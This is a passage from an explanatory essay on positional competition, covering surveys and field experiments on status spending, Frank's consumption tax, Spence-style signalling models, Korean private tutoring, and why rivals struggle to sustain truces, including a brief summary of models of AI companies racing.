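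Frank reports the same contrast between houses and holidays. He says most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house among 2,000-square-foot houses than a 4,000-square-foot house among 6,000-square-foot ones. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday when others have six than two weeks when others have one.

Later surveys had broadly similar results. *Mea Culpa*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, cites a 2007 study in which a random sample of Swedes treated income and cars as highly positional, but not leisure or car safety. In a 2005 survey of students in Costa Rica, about 45 percent of the benefit of a higher income came from having more than other people.

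The people surveyed didn't have to give up any money, and their answers may reflect something other than a concern for rank in income. *What motivates positional concerns for income?* points out that people usually earn more by working more, so a choice about relative income may partly be a choice about relative leisure. Its participants followed others more when the question allowed for both motives. Even an honest answer shows what someone would choose, which may not be what would make them happiest.

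### Richer neighbours

*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2005) used people's reported happiness rather than their answers to hypothetical questions. It combined a survey of 8,944 Americans, who rated their happiness from 1 to 7, with data on average earnings in their areas. Among people with the same income, those in higher-earning areas were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about as large a drop in happiness as a similar fall in a person's own income.

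If that is right, a pay rise for everyone in an area would leave them about as happy as before. But people were not randomly assigned to their neighbourhoods. Luttmer followed the same people over several years and found no sign that the result came from unhappy people moving to rich areas. Richer areas may still differ in other ways that affect happiness.

*Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) used newer Gallup data and found that higher incomes in a person's own postal district were associated with greater well-being, while higher incomes across the metropolitan area were associated with less. Luttmer's areas typically held more than 100,000 people, so the two studies may not conflict. But the newer result is some evidence against Frank's argument that people care most about their rank among those nearby. Rich neighbours may pay for better parks and schools,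 which could outweigh the discomfort of comparison. High incomes across a city also push up rents, which leaves tenants worse off even if they never compare incomes.

Frank also cites Japan, where income per person rose many times over after 1960 while average reported happiness barely changed. Richer people within a country are happier, however, so he concludes that relative income matters more than absolute income. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008. They found that people in richer countries are generally happier, and that changes to the Japanese survey's questions had hidden a rise in satisfaction.

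### What happens when the neighbours win a BMW

The Dutch Postcode Lottery comes close to an ideal experiment. Each week it picks a postal code at random and gives cash and a new BMW to the people there who bought tickets. A code has about 19 households, and about a third of them typically play. The prize is worth about eight months of household income, and the neighbours who didn't play get nothing.

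Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, found that non-players who lived next door to winners spent more on cars than other non-players. Because chance picked the winners, the neighbours' win must have caused the difference. (Most of the winners sold their BMWs.)

However, the neighbours didn't report being less happy. They may have bought cars to keep up, or because they were thinking about cars more or had learned about a good model from the people next door. The study is good evidence that spending spreads between neighbours, but it doesn't show that the spending made anyone worse off.

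In a newer study of Canadian lotteries, Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2020) found that larger wins led to more borrowing and more bankruptcies among the winner's neighbours. Bankruptcy is a clearer sign of harm than a new car, although very few of the neighbours went bankrupt.

### The platinum card

In most studies, it is hard to tell whether people buy a luxury for its quality or its status. In *Status Goods*, Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues (2017) separated the two with the help of an Indonesian bank. The bank's platinum card normally required an income of about $35,500 a year, and only 10 percent of the bank's card customers qualified.

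The bank offered some customers with gold cards an upgrade to the platinum card. It offered others the same services at the same price, but on a card that looked like their old one. Of those offered the platinum card, 21.0 percent accepted, compared with 13.7 percent of the others. Bursztyn and colleagues put the value of the card's status at about $15.50 a year, but they call this figure suggestive because it relies on a price discount that the bank didn't offer at random.

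Some customers may just have liked the platinum card's dark purple design. A second experiment dealt with this by offering people who already had platinum cards a more expensive "diamond" card with the same functions. When the bank made only the offer, 22 percent accepted. When it also told them that people with lower incomes could now get a platinum card, 41 percent accepted. The news probably made their platinum cards less valuable as a sign of wealth, since it didn't change what the cards could do.

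This is the most direct evidence of a positional externality, though it comes from only 93 customers. If the two groups were about the same size, the difference was about nine people.

We can learn little from the experiments about how much status-seeking wastes. The fee for a platinum card goes to the bank, and a purple card costs about as much to make as a gold one, so most of the money is a transfer, as in Munger's classroom. A mansion is much more wasteful than a credit card, even if both are meant to impress the same people.

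### Should governments tax luxury spending?

Frank proposes a steeply progressive consumption tax. Each household would report its income, subtract what it saved and pay tax on the rest above an exempt amount, at rates that rise with its spending. For example, a family that earns $300,000 and saves $100,000, with $30,000 exempt, would pay tax on $170,000. If its top rate were 50 percent, a new kitchen that costs $100,000 would really cost it $150,000. The case for the tax rests on five premises:

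1. People compare themselves with others, and can't easily avoid it.
2. A tax would reduce the total cost of the rivalry and not just move it elsewhere.
3. Existing taxes don't already correct the problem.
4. The harm to people who fall behind is a good enough reason for the government to act.
5. The spending that the tax discourages doesn't produce something more valuable.

In the display model, if the government taxed display at 50 percent and shared the revenue equally, people would spend a quarter of their income on display instead of half. At 100 percent, they would spend nothing on it. But also taxing ordinary goods at the same rate would leave spending unchanged, because the relative price of the two would stay the same. Frank's tax therefore helps only if luxuries are more positional than basic goods, or if purchases are more positional than savings and leisure. The surveys support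 the second condition for leisure, but not directly for savings.

#### Can people choose their rivals?

One objection is that people can avoid these comparisons. Somebody who hates being the poorest person on the street can move, or stop comparing possessions with the neighbours. Frank's own work on wages partly supports this objection. He argues that people who value high rank can pay for it by working with less productive colleagues for less than they could earn elsewhere, and that those colleagues get something in return for being outranked.

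Frank replies that many comparisons are unavoidable. A job candidate can't choose the other candidates. Spending at the top can also affect people who have never met the rich, because each group influences the one just below it. The median size of a new American house rose from 1,500 square feet in 1970 to more than 2,300 in 2000, while the median family's income hardly changed.

Besides comparison, that rise may have come from builders making a larger share of new houses for richer buyers, or from easier borrowing. The argument about job candidates doesn't depend on the housing figures, though, and moving to another street wouldn't help the candidates.

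#### Will the rivalry move?

If big houses become too expensive, people may compete over job titles, fitness or their children's schools instead. Frank's tax is harder to avoid than a tax on yachts because it covers almost all spending. This shift in rivalry could even be an improvement if the new contest uses fewer resources or has useful by-products, as when neighbours try to outrun each other. But if people work longer hours to get a better title, they give up the leisure that Frank wants to protect. None of the experiments above tests which outcome is more likely.

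Hanson wants the principle applied consistently. In *Against Makeup?*, on Overcoming Bias, he asks whether people like Frank will support taxes and subsidies wherever the evidence supports them, or only where it suits their politics. He thinks the evidence also supports subsidies for health, clean air and safer devices.

#### Are taxes already high enough?

If 45 cents of the benefit of an extra dollar comes from outranking other people, as the Costa Rican survey suggests, those people lose 45 cents. A 45 percent tax on that dollar would then roughly match the reward for earning it to its value to everyone. Many people in rich countries already pay close to that on an extra dollar, counting income, payroll and sales taxes. In a passage that appears in Offsetting Behaviour's *positional goods remove all vices* (2009), Hanson argues that because large taxes on work already exist, the evidence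 doesn't obviously support larger ones.

The objection is a good one against raising taxes on work, but a weaker one against replacing one tax with another. An income tax applies equally to $100,000 a family saves and $100,000 it spends on a kitchen, while Frank's tax applies only to the money spent on the kitchen. The 45 percent figure is also very uncertain, because it comes from students answering hypothetical questions.

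#### Does envy deserve a policy?

Frank argues that much of the harm from positional spending has nothing to do with envy. In the United States, a family that spends less on housing than others may have to send its children to a worse school, even if it doesn't care what the neighbours think. He is responding to the view, held by many people, that governments shouldn't make policy to satisfy envy any more than they should try to please sadists. He adds that a government that taxes positional spending isn't endorsing envy, just as one that charges for pollution isn't endorsing pollution.

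The display model suggests another reply. If we ignore both the pain of being outranked and the pleasure of outranking others, only the first part of the formula, ln(1 − s), is left, and people still give up half of their ordinary goods for nothing. The objection defeats the case for the tax only if we count the winners' pleasure and ignore the losers' pain, which would be hard to justify.

#### Does striving pay off for everyone?

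In a review of Frank's book *The Darwin Economy*, Bates (2012) argues that we should weigh the costs of status-seeking against its contribution to technological progress, which Adam Smith had recognised. McClure and Lee (2024), in *Creative Destruction versus Robert Frank's Progressive Consumption Tax*, make the related objection that capitalism often turns luxuries into necessities. The first mobile phones were luxuries, and the rich people who bought them helped pay for the cheaper phones that followed.

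Frank answered an earlier version of this argument in 2006. He wrote that a consumption tax would encourage people to save more, and that the savings would pay for investment, including research and better machines. The economy would grow faster, so people would eventually consume more than they would have without the tax. This works only if people save the money and it pays for new projects. If they use it to buy existing shares or land, much of the effect may be to raise their prices.

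Early buyers of luxuries sometimes help everyone else, but buyers of a new kind of phone do this much more than buyers of a larger house. Frank's tax would treat both purchases the same, so it would discourage some useful purchases along with wasteful ones.

The rich might also lose from the tax even if it makes people better off on average. In the display model everyone is the same, so everyone gains when they all cut back. *Cardinal Sins?* analyses a model in which incomes differ and finds that the best outcome for society can leave the rich worse off. It compares them to a factory that pays to clean up a river it pollutes, while only the people downstream benefit.

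## Do contests for school places and jobs sort people or waste their effort?

In Frank's example, the interviewer couldn't tell from the expensive suits who would do the job best. A degree might help show this if people who would be bad at the job also find the course harder. Economists call this signalling, which means spending money or effort to show a quality that others can't see directly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001) presents it as a response to the used-car problem, since good sellers can pay to prove how good they are.

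### Schooling that teaches nothing

The standard model comes from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973). The University of Ferrara's *Spence's Job Market Signaling Model* sets out the numerical example, in which some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, but employers can't tell them apart. An amount y of schooling costs the first group y and the second only y/2, because the second group learns more easily. The schooling doesn't make anybody more productive.

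Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount y* of schooling, and 1 to everyone else. Each worker then chooses either no schooling or exactly y*.

| Worker | Nets without schooling | Nets with schooling | Goes to school if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produces 1 | 1 | 2 − y* | y* is below 1 |
| Produces 2 | 1 | 2 − y*/2 | y* is below 2 |

Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. The lowest, just over 1, costs the able workers about 0.5 and leaves them with 1.5. A requirement of 1.9 is also an equilibrium, though it sorts people no better and leaves the able workers with only 1.05.

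If nobody signalled, employers would pay everyone the average output, which is 2 − q when a fraction q of workers are of the low type. With signalling, the able net 1.5 and the others get 1. So if fewer than half of workers are of the low type, even the able would be better off without signalling. With 20 percent low types, for example, everyone would earn 1.8 if nobody signalled.

If 70 percent are low types, the able gain from signalling, netting 1.5 instead of 1.3. But the low types drop from 1.3 to 1, and the average falls by 0.15. *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling* (Autor, 2016) uses Spence's model to show that a free market can produce too much information, because finding out who is able may cost more than the knowledge is worth to society.

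An able worker can't escape by being the only one to skip school, since employers would assume they were a low type and pay them 1. Even a market that starts without signalling may not stay that way. Suppose 20 percent of workers are low types and everyone earns 1.8, until one employer offers 2 to anybody with 0.3 of schooling. Able workers accept because they net 1.85, while low types stay because they would net only 1.7. But after the able workers leave, the low types earn just 1, so 0.3 of schooling becomes worthwhile for them too. To attract only able workers, employers must keep raising the schooling requirement until it passes 1. Able workers then net only 1.5, less than the 1.8 they earned at the start.

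### What share of the gain does signalling waste?

In Spence's example, able workers spend 0.5 to raise their wage by 1, so they lose half the gain. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (Frankel and Kartik, 2026) shows what determines this share when people's quality varies continuously.

Let θ be a person's quality. Someone whom others believe to have quality θ receives a reward of sθ^β, where s is the size of the stakes and β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived quality. If β is 2, for example, a person who seems 1 percent better gets about 2 percent more. Reaching level a, such as a test score, takes a person of quality θ an effort of D(a)/θ^σ, where D(a) is the difficulty of that level and σ measures how fast the effort needed falls as quality rises.

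In a separating equilibrium, people of different quality choose different levels, so each level reveals who chose it. Frankel and Kartik show that everyone then spends the same share of their reward on signalling:

share wasted = β/(β + σ)

The share is relative to what people would get if they could prove their quality for free, which is their private surplus.

To see why, consider a person who could go slightly further and pass for someone slightly better. In equilibrium, the extra cost exactly equals the extra reward:

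(dD/dθ)/θ^σ = sβθ^(β−1)

Multiplying both sides by θ^σ and adding up from the lowest quality, where nobody signals, gives the difficulty of the level each person reaches:

D = sβθ^(β+σ)/(β + σ)

Dividing this by θ^σ gives what the person pays, which is β/(β + σ) times the reward sθ^β.

If β, σ and s all equal 1 and level a has difficulty a, someone of quality 4 reaches level 8 and receives a reward of 4. The effort required is 8/4 = 2, half the reward. To pass for quality 5, the same person would have to reach level 12.5, which would take 12.5/4 = 3.125 in effort. The reward would be 5, leaving 1.875 instead of 2.

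#### Harder tests and lower stakes

If the test becomes twice as hard at every level, the person of quality 4 needs to reach only level 4 and still spends 2. The test is also harder for weaker candidates, so a lower score is enough to keep them from imitating stronger ones. But in Tullock's contest, total spending falls if each extra unit of effort requires more spending than the last.

Halving the stakes cuts the person's reward from 4 to 2 and the effort they put in from 2 to 1. People waste less effort in total, but the waste still equals half the reward.

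Frankel and Kartik apply this to admissions tests. In the model, the share wasted stays the same whether tests are made shorter and simpler, as some people want in order to reduce stress, or harder, as others want in order to make admission more selective. A test that gave stronger students a bigger relative advantage would reduce the share. With β at 1, raising σ from 1 to 3 cuts it from 50 to 25 percent.

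The result depends on difficulty raising the effort required of everyone in the same proportion. It could fail if some students are good at tests regardless of their ability in the subject. Frankel and Kartik don't estimate β or σ for any real exam, so the formula shows what affects the waste but not how large it is in practice.

#### More candidates, fewer places

When candidates compete for one place, each candidate's reward is a chance of being the best. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a candidate of quality θ beats one rival with probability θ and all N − 1 rivals with probability θ^(N−1), so β in the formula is N − 1. If σ is 1, the share wasted is (N − 1)/N, the same as the dissipation rate in Tullock's raffle.

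More rivals for a single place increase the waste because small differences in quality matter more. Moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th raises a candidate's chance of beating one rival from 80 to 90 percent, but it nearly triples the chance of beating all nine rivals in a field of ten, from 13 to 39 percent. If there are five places for the same ten candidates, the same improvement raises the chance of winning one only from 98 percent to almost 100, so a strong candidate has little reason to push further.

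Frankel and Kartik prove that more candidates or fewer places increase the share wasted at every level of quality. With a fixed number of places, the total waste approaches the full value of the places as the number of similar candidates grows.

### When sorting repays its cost

In Spence's example, workers produce the same amount whether or not employers know which of them are more able. In practice, employers can use that knowledge to put people in jobs that suit them. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* analyses models in which a person's output depends on both schooling and the job.

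We can add a second job to Spence's example. An able worker would produce 4 in it, but a less able worker would do so much damage that no employer would hire someone whose ability was unknown. Once employers can identify able workers, they pay them 4. The schooling requirement must then rise to just over 3 to keep less able workers out. That much schooling costs each able worker 1.5, leaving them with 2.5. Without signalling, each would produce only 2 in the ordinary job, so society gains 0.5 per able worker, net of schooling costs.

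If able people would produce only 2.5 in the second job, the schooling requirement would be 1.5 and they would net 1.75, so society would be better off without the sorting. Extra schooling uses up half of the extra output, because a better job is also more tempting to imitators.

Frankel and Kartik make a similar comparison between signalling and pooling, where nobody signals and employers treat everyone as average. In their model, employers invest more in workers they believe are better, for example by training them. Suppose β and σ are both 2, so a worker known to have quality θ is worth θ² and signalling wastes half of that. The average quality is 2 in both rows.

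| How quality is spread | Value per worker with pooling | With sorting, before signalling costs | With sorting, after signalling costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 4 | 4 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Half below about 0.6, a few near 10 | 4 | 11.1 | 5.6 |

Sorting is worthwhile only in the second row, where people differ so much that treating them all as average is a serious mistake. A large share wasted therefore doesn't prove that society should stop sorting people.

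### Does schooling teach or only sort?

Data on earnings and schooling alone aren't enough to tell whether these contests sort people or waste their effort. In Spence's example, people with schooling earn twice as much as the others, although they learned nothing useful.

One approach is to compare people with the same skills but different certificates. Damon Clark and Paco Martorell (2014) compared American students who barely passed the exam required for a high school diploma with those who barely failed. The two groups were almost equally skilled, and the diploma had little effect on their earnings.

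John Tyler, Richard Murnane and John Willett (2000) studied the GED, an alternative certificate for people who left high school early. States set different passing marks, so people with the same score could have the certificate in one state but not another. The certificate raised the earnings of young white dropouts by 10 to 19 percent but had no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts.

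Researchers can also test for sorting by checking whether school-leaving laws change the behaviour of students they don't directly affect. Suppose a state raises the school-leaving age from 16 to 17. If school only teaches skills, students who already planned to stay until 17 have no reason to change their plans. If school also sorts people, those students may stay until 18 to remain ahead of the new 17-year-old leavers. Kevin Lang and David Kropp found in 1986 that enrolment also rose among students whom such laws didn't directly affect. But states that changed their laws may have differed in other ways that kept students in school.

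None of these studies measures how much of education's reward comes from signalling. The first two isolate only the value of a certificate, but employers may learn more from how many years a person studied or which university they attended.

Schooling can become a race even when it teaches useful skills. In Kuhle's (2026) *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans*, schooling makes people more productive, but part of their extra pay comes from beating others to a share of monopoly profits. If 60 percent of the extra pay reflects higher productivity, a course that raises someone's pay by 10 adds only 6 to the economy. If that course costs 8, it is worthwhile for the student but not for society.

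### Private tutoring in South Korea

South Korean students spend 3.6 hours a week on private tutoring, compared with an average of 0.6 across the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to the Korea Labor Institute's *한국 교육의 고비용ㆍ고부담 양상과 AI의 활용 가능* (2026). They also score higher in international mathematics tests, with 527 against an average of 472. Both tutoring and the country's schools may contribute to those scores.

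*Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea* (Kim, Tertilt and Yum, 2024) links this spending to the country's very low birth rate. If parents want their children to keep up with other people's children, each child costs more, so they have fewer.

Poorer families seem to spend less on tutoring when rich families do. Between 2009 and 2015, some regions banned late-evening lessons at cram schools, which mainly reduced spending by rich families. Few children from poorer families attended that late, so if those families also spent less, they were probably reacting to the rich. The estimate suggests that when the richest 15 percent cut their spending on tutoring by 10 percent, the share of household spending that poorer families devote to it falls by about half a percentage point, from an average of 6 percent.

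This estimate is imprecise. Regions tended to change their curfews at about the same time, and when Kim and colleagues allowed for changes that affected the whole country in a given year, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

Kim and colleagues then built a model in which parents choose how many children to have and how much to spend on each one's education. Parents in the model compare their children's future earning power with that of the top 15 percent. They set the model's parameters to match data on Korean families, including the curfew estimate, and then removed the comparison from the model. The results are for women born between 1970 and 1975.

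| In the model | With comparison | Without comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Children per woman | 1.92 | 2.45 |
| Education spending per child, poorest fifth | 13.6% of income | 5.0% |
| Education spending per child, richest fifth | 10.2% of income | 6.3% |
| Childlessness, poorest fifth | 5.2% | 0.2% |

In Kim and colleagues' model, births rise by 28 percent, and the poorest families change their behaviour the most. This figure is sensitive to how the model is built, since an April 2022 draft of the same paper put the increase at 15 percent. Another team attributes much of the low birth rate to the expectation that mothers will do most of the childcare. That team found that removing the cost of this expectation raised births by 11.2 percent, but when Kim and colleagues removed it from their model, births rose by only 2.9 percent.

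In the model, tutoring teaches useful skills, so less of it would make the next generation less productive. Kim and colleagues note that this loss would disappear if exam preparation taught children only how to take tests. Some evidence suggests that private lessons have low returns for the youngest children. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Childcare Policy Institute "Minimal Academic Achievement Effects of Private Education for Infants"*, 81.2 percent of five-year-olds have private lessons, and the institute found that the lessons had little effect on attainment.

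#### The fall in 2025

South Korea's National Assembly Library reports that the number of pupils fell from 5.73 million in 2017 to 5.13 million in 2024, while spending on tutoring rose from 18.7 trillion won to more than 29 trillion. Tutoring spending per pupil therefore rose about 74 percent, before adjusting for inflation.

Total private education spending fell by 5.7 percent to 27.5 trillion won in 2025, and the share of pupils taking private lessons fell from 80.0 to 75.7 percent (The Financial News, *Ministry says "private education spending has begun to fall"*, 2026). It was the first fall since 2020, when the pandemic disrupted lessons. The education ministry gave some of the credit to after-school programmes and educational broadcasts (The Asia Business Daily, 2026). The main teachers' federation said that families had run out of money, and analysts cited by The Financial News pointed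 to fewer pupils and weaker household spending.

The details partly support the teachers' explanation. Participation fell by 5.3 percentage points among low-income pupils, twice as much as among high-income ones. Average spending among all pupils who still had lessons rose by 2.0 percent from 2024, slightly less than inflation, to 604,000 won a month. But spending rose by more than 3 percent among pupils in the last two years of school, who are closest to the university entrance exam. If the rivalry were easing, we would expect spending to fall among these pupils too.

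### Research assistants with better tools

Many people who want an economics PhD first work as research assistants for about two years, hoping for a strong recommendation letter. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models what happens to these pre-doctoral jobs when AI tools make every professor and assistant more productive.

More assistants earn strong letters, but the number of PhD places stays the same. If there are 100 places and the number of strong letters rises from 200 to 400, the chance that a strong letter leads to a place falls from 50 to 25 percent. Assistants then need to produce more to stand out, and Wang concludes that this competition uses up at least part of the productivity gain.

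This result comes from a model, and Wang has no data on whether AI has raised entry standards. Wang suggests testing whether successful applicants now have more research to their name while the number of places has stayed the same. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the number of places is fixed, and even if it is right, the additional research may benefit other people.

Spence's example shows how such gains can disappear. If a new tool halves the cost of schooling for both groups, the schooling requirement must rise from just over 1 to just over 2 to still separate them. The more able group then gets twice as much schooling at the same total cost of about 0.5.

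A tool that mainly helps less able candidates leaves able ones worse off. Suppose it cuts the less able worker's cost of schooling from y to 0.6y and leaves the able worker's cost at y/2. The schooling requirement then rises to about 1.67, and the able worker's cost to about 0.83. If the tool removed the cost difference entirely, schooling would no longer distinguish the two types. Wang expects something like this to happen to tidy code and polished literature reviews, so professors would have to judge assistants more by their original ideas.

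Standards in economics were rising long before these tools existed. Wang cites work by David Card and Stefano DellaVigna showing that acceptance rates at the top five journals fell from about 15 percent in the 1970s to 6 percent in the early 2010s, while the average paper became nearly three times as long. Some of the extra length consists of checks that make the results more reliable, so not all of the added work was wasted.

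## Why is it hard for rivals to agree to stop?

The rivals in most of these races would gain if they all cut back together. In the 100-unit game, the firms net 20 each if both spend and 50 each if neither does. But a firm that spends alone nets 60, so if they play only once, neither can count on the other to hold back. Real rivals usually compete more than once. Cities apply for grants every year, for example, so a city that broke a truce would soon face the others again.

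### Repeating the 100-unit game

Suppose the two firms compete for a new prize of 100 in every round. Each spends nothing as long as the other has spent nothing, but once either spends, both spend in every later round.

Let δ be the discount factor, which is what 1 unit in the next round is worth today. It is below 1 because people prefer to have money sooner and because the game may end before the next round. A firm that holds back gets 50 every round, while one that cheats gets 60 once and 20 from then on. Holding back is at least as good if

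50/(1 − δ) ≥ 60 + 20δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (60 − 50)/(60 − 20) = 0.25

So a truce can last even between firms that value the next round's money at only a quarter of today's. The punishment doesn't have to last forever. If both firms respond to cheating by spending for one round and then make peace, the firm that cheated gains 10 at first and loses 30 in the next round, so the truce can last if firms value the next round's money at a third or more of today's.

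Most firms are far more patient than that, yet many races continue. One reason is that spending in every round is also an equilibrium, so a truce can last once it starts, but rivals may never start one. A truce also depends on rivals competing for the prize repeatedly. A firm that could win a market permanently with one big push wouldn't worry much about later rounds.

A known end date also makes it harder for rivals to cooperate. If both firms know which round is the last, neither has a reason to hold back in it. Neither can then deter the other in the second-to-last round by threatening to punish it in the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. But the two players in Flood and Dresher's 100-round game often cooperated, so people don't follow this logic exactly.

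### When cheating is hard to see

The threshold of 0.25 assumes that the honest firm notices the cheating at once. If a cheat stays hidden for two rounds, it collects 60 twice before the punishment starts, so holding back requires

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 60 + 60δ + 20δ²/(1 − δ)

This means δ² must be at least 0.25, so δ must be at least 0.5. The threshold rises to about 0.71 if cheating stays hidden for four rounds and 0.89 if it stays hidden for twelve.

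In the 100-unit game, a firm whose share dropped from 50 to 10 would know immediately that its rival had cheated. Cheating can stay hidden only if results arrive late or depend partly on luck. For example, a lobbyist who loses a vote can't easily tell whether the other side broke a truce or just had a better case.

Luck also causes false alarms. Suppose that after one peaceful round in ten, a firm wrongly concludes that the other has cheated. If the punishment is permanent, the truce lasts only ten rounds on average. If the punishment lasts one round, the truce resumes each time, and each firm averages about 47 a round instead of 50. But such a short punishment doesn't deter cheating that takes a long time to detect. A firm that can cheat for four rounds before it is caught gains 40 and loses only 30 in the one round of punishment.

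Verification, such as inspections or shared accounts, helps with both problems. It exposes cheating sooner and makes honest rivals less likely to punish each other by mistake.

### More rivals, newcomers and unequal strength

In Tullock's raffle, a truce is harder to sustain with more rivals. If nobody else spends anything, a token effort wins the whole prize of 100. With n equal rivals, each gets 100/n a round under a truce and nets only 100/n² when everyone competes. The truce therefore lasts only if the discount factor δ is at least n/(n + 1).

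| Rivals | Each gets under a truce | Each nets if all compete | Lowest δ if a cheat is caught at once | Lowest δ if it stays hidden for 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 0.67 | 0.967 |
| 4 | 25 | 6.25 | 0.80 | 0.982 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.992 |

If rounds are monthly and cheating takes a year to discover, ten rivals can keep a truce only if they value next year's money at least 91 percent as much as this year's. An interest rate slightly above 10 percent would end the truce.

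An agreement may work without every rival, though. Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, asks how many people must hold back for them to benefit, even if nobody else does. In one of his examples, a harbour clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to sail only a third of the time, they have 30 vessels in the harbour at any one time, which leaves room for the other ten to sail whenever they like. The 90 resent the ten, who do best, but still benefit from the agreement.

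Agreeing to stop becomes much harder as the number of owners grows. With 110 owners, 105 would have to take part, and with 120, all of them would. On a busy road, driving less may achieve nothing, because new drivers fill whatever space the others leave.

A truce can even attract newcomers who wipe out its benefits. In the version of the raffle where people could earn 1 in productive work, ten enter and each nets 1. If those ten agreed to stop competing and split the prize, each would get 10, and other people would leave their jobs to claim a share. If the members couldn't keep them out, people would keep joining until 100 of them each received 1 for doing nothing useful. Together they would have given up work worth 100, as much as the whole prize, so the truce would save nothing.

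Unequal rivals also have to agree on how to divide the prize. In the raffle where effort costs one side three times as much as the other, the stronger side nets 56.25 and the weaker 6.25, so the stronger side would refuse an equal split of 50 each. Both would gain from any split that gave the stronger side between 56.25 and 93.75. But the weaker side has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and a side that expects to be stronger next year may prefer to wait.

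### When each would stop if the others did

Repetition changes what kind of game the two firms are playing. Suppose δ is 0.5 and each firm chooses one of two plans for the whole game, either holding back until the other spends or spending in every round. The table shows what each plan is worth in today's money.

| | B holds back until A spends | B always spends |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back until B spends** | A 100, B 100 | A 30, B 80 |
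| **A always spends** | A 80, B 30 | A 40, B 40 |

Here, each firm does best by choosing the same plan as the other, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where spending is better whatever the other firm does. Game theorists call the firms' situation an assurance game, because each would stop if it were sure the other would. A firm should try holding back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will too.

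Schelling considers this difference more important than the exact payoffs. In a prisoner's dilemma, people need coercion, an enforceable contract or some other way to make each person's choice depend on everyone else's. In an assurance game, talking may be enough, because nobody wants to break the agreement if they expect the others to keep it. A large enough group can also start the change and make it worthwhile for everyone else to follow. Without such a group, people can stay stuck for years, each waiting for the others to move first.

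It also matters whether rivals can see what others are doing. Some people would carry a weapon only if others did. They can see when it is safe to go unarmed if weapons are visible, but they have to guess if weapons are concealed. Schelling suggests that reliable weapons checks could help even if nobody could ban weapons.

Two models from 2026 apply similar reasoning to companies that develop AI. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) considers two firms whose progress increases the risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each would stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, they don't race beyond that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they find out too slowly, both may race until the disaster happens. When firms also doubt each other's rationality, faster detection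 can make things worse, because a firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down without stopping, and restraint is harder to sustain if they can hide internal progress and build a bigger lead before their rival responds. These results are theoretical, and the main harm in both models is the shared risk of disaster rather than spending that cancels out.

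### Why hockey players might vote for helmets

In 1969, Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a blow with a hockey stick. Few players wore helmets at the time. One player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear one, but that he didn't "because the other guys don't". He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Green's teammate Don Awrey said he would start wearing one whatever anybody thought, but Schelling noted that television viewers in Boston could see him still playing without one.

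Suppose a helmet's protection is worth 6 to a player, but players without helmets gain an advantage worth 10 over opponents who wear them, and those opponents lose 10.

| One player | Everyone else goes bareheaded | Everyone else wears a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes bareheaded** | 0 | 10 |
| **Wears a helmet** | −4 | 6 |

Each player does better without a helmet, whatever the others do, so nobody wears one and they all get 0. But a vote on a helmet rule is a choice between nobody wearing a helmet and everybody wearing one. A player who skates without a helmet should therefore vote for the rule, because it gives him 6 instead of 0. The Taipei Times (2005) reports that players almost always favour such a rule in secret ballots.

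The players *Newsweek* quoted gave several reasons for not wearing helmets, and the type of game depends on the reason. If a helmet really makes a player less effective, as many believed, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and players will take their helmets off again if the league drops the rule. If players mainly fear ridicule, it may be an assurance game, because wearing a helmet looks timid only while few players do it. The league could then drop the rule once everyone was used to helmets.

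A rule can also change what people infer about someone from a choice. Schelling points out that nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing a batting helmet that the league requires. He also mentions that a proposal to make tuxedos optional at a school dance disappointed boys who liked having to wear one but wouldn't have rented one on their own.

But majority support doesn't prove that a rule benefits everyone. A few players may value the freedom to play without a helmet more than the protection it gives, and the spectators don't get a vote. Schelling adds that people who solve such a problem may harm other people by doing so, as conspirators do when they organize a monopoly.

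### An agreement to stop can be a cartel

If two companies each spend 30 on advertisements that cancel out, together they could save 60 by agreeing to stop. But while discussing advertising, they could also discuss prices. When the bakers in the earlier example agreed to charge 5 instead of 3, they gained 200 a day and their customers lost 240.

*Antitrust and Positional Arms Races* (Sabin, 2007) examines how American law treated such agreements at the time. The Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade, but the courts apply the ban only to unreasonable ones. They condemn agreements to fix prices, limit output or divide up a market, whatever the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A joint production cut like the one Chinese solar glass makers planned would fall in the first group, even if it prevented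 waste.

Four cases show how hard it was to predict the result:

- **Racing tyres:** Some drivers in New England were gaining an edge by buying new tyre designs, so an association of drivers and track owners required everyone to use a single brand for a year. A tyre maker sued. The trial court ruled against the association, but in 1984 an appeals court allowed the rule, partly because it saved money and made the drivers' skill matter more.
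- **Engineers:** In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition led to inferior work, but the Court refused to accept a defence that treats competition itself as unreasonable.
- **Dentists:** In 1999, the Court was more open to a dental association's limits on advertising about price and quality. It said that they deserved a full analysis because patients can't easily judge such claims.
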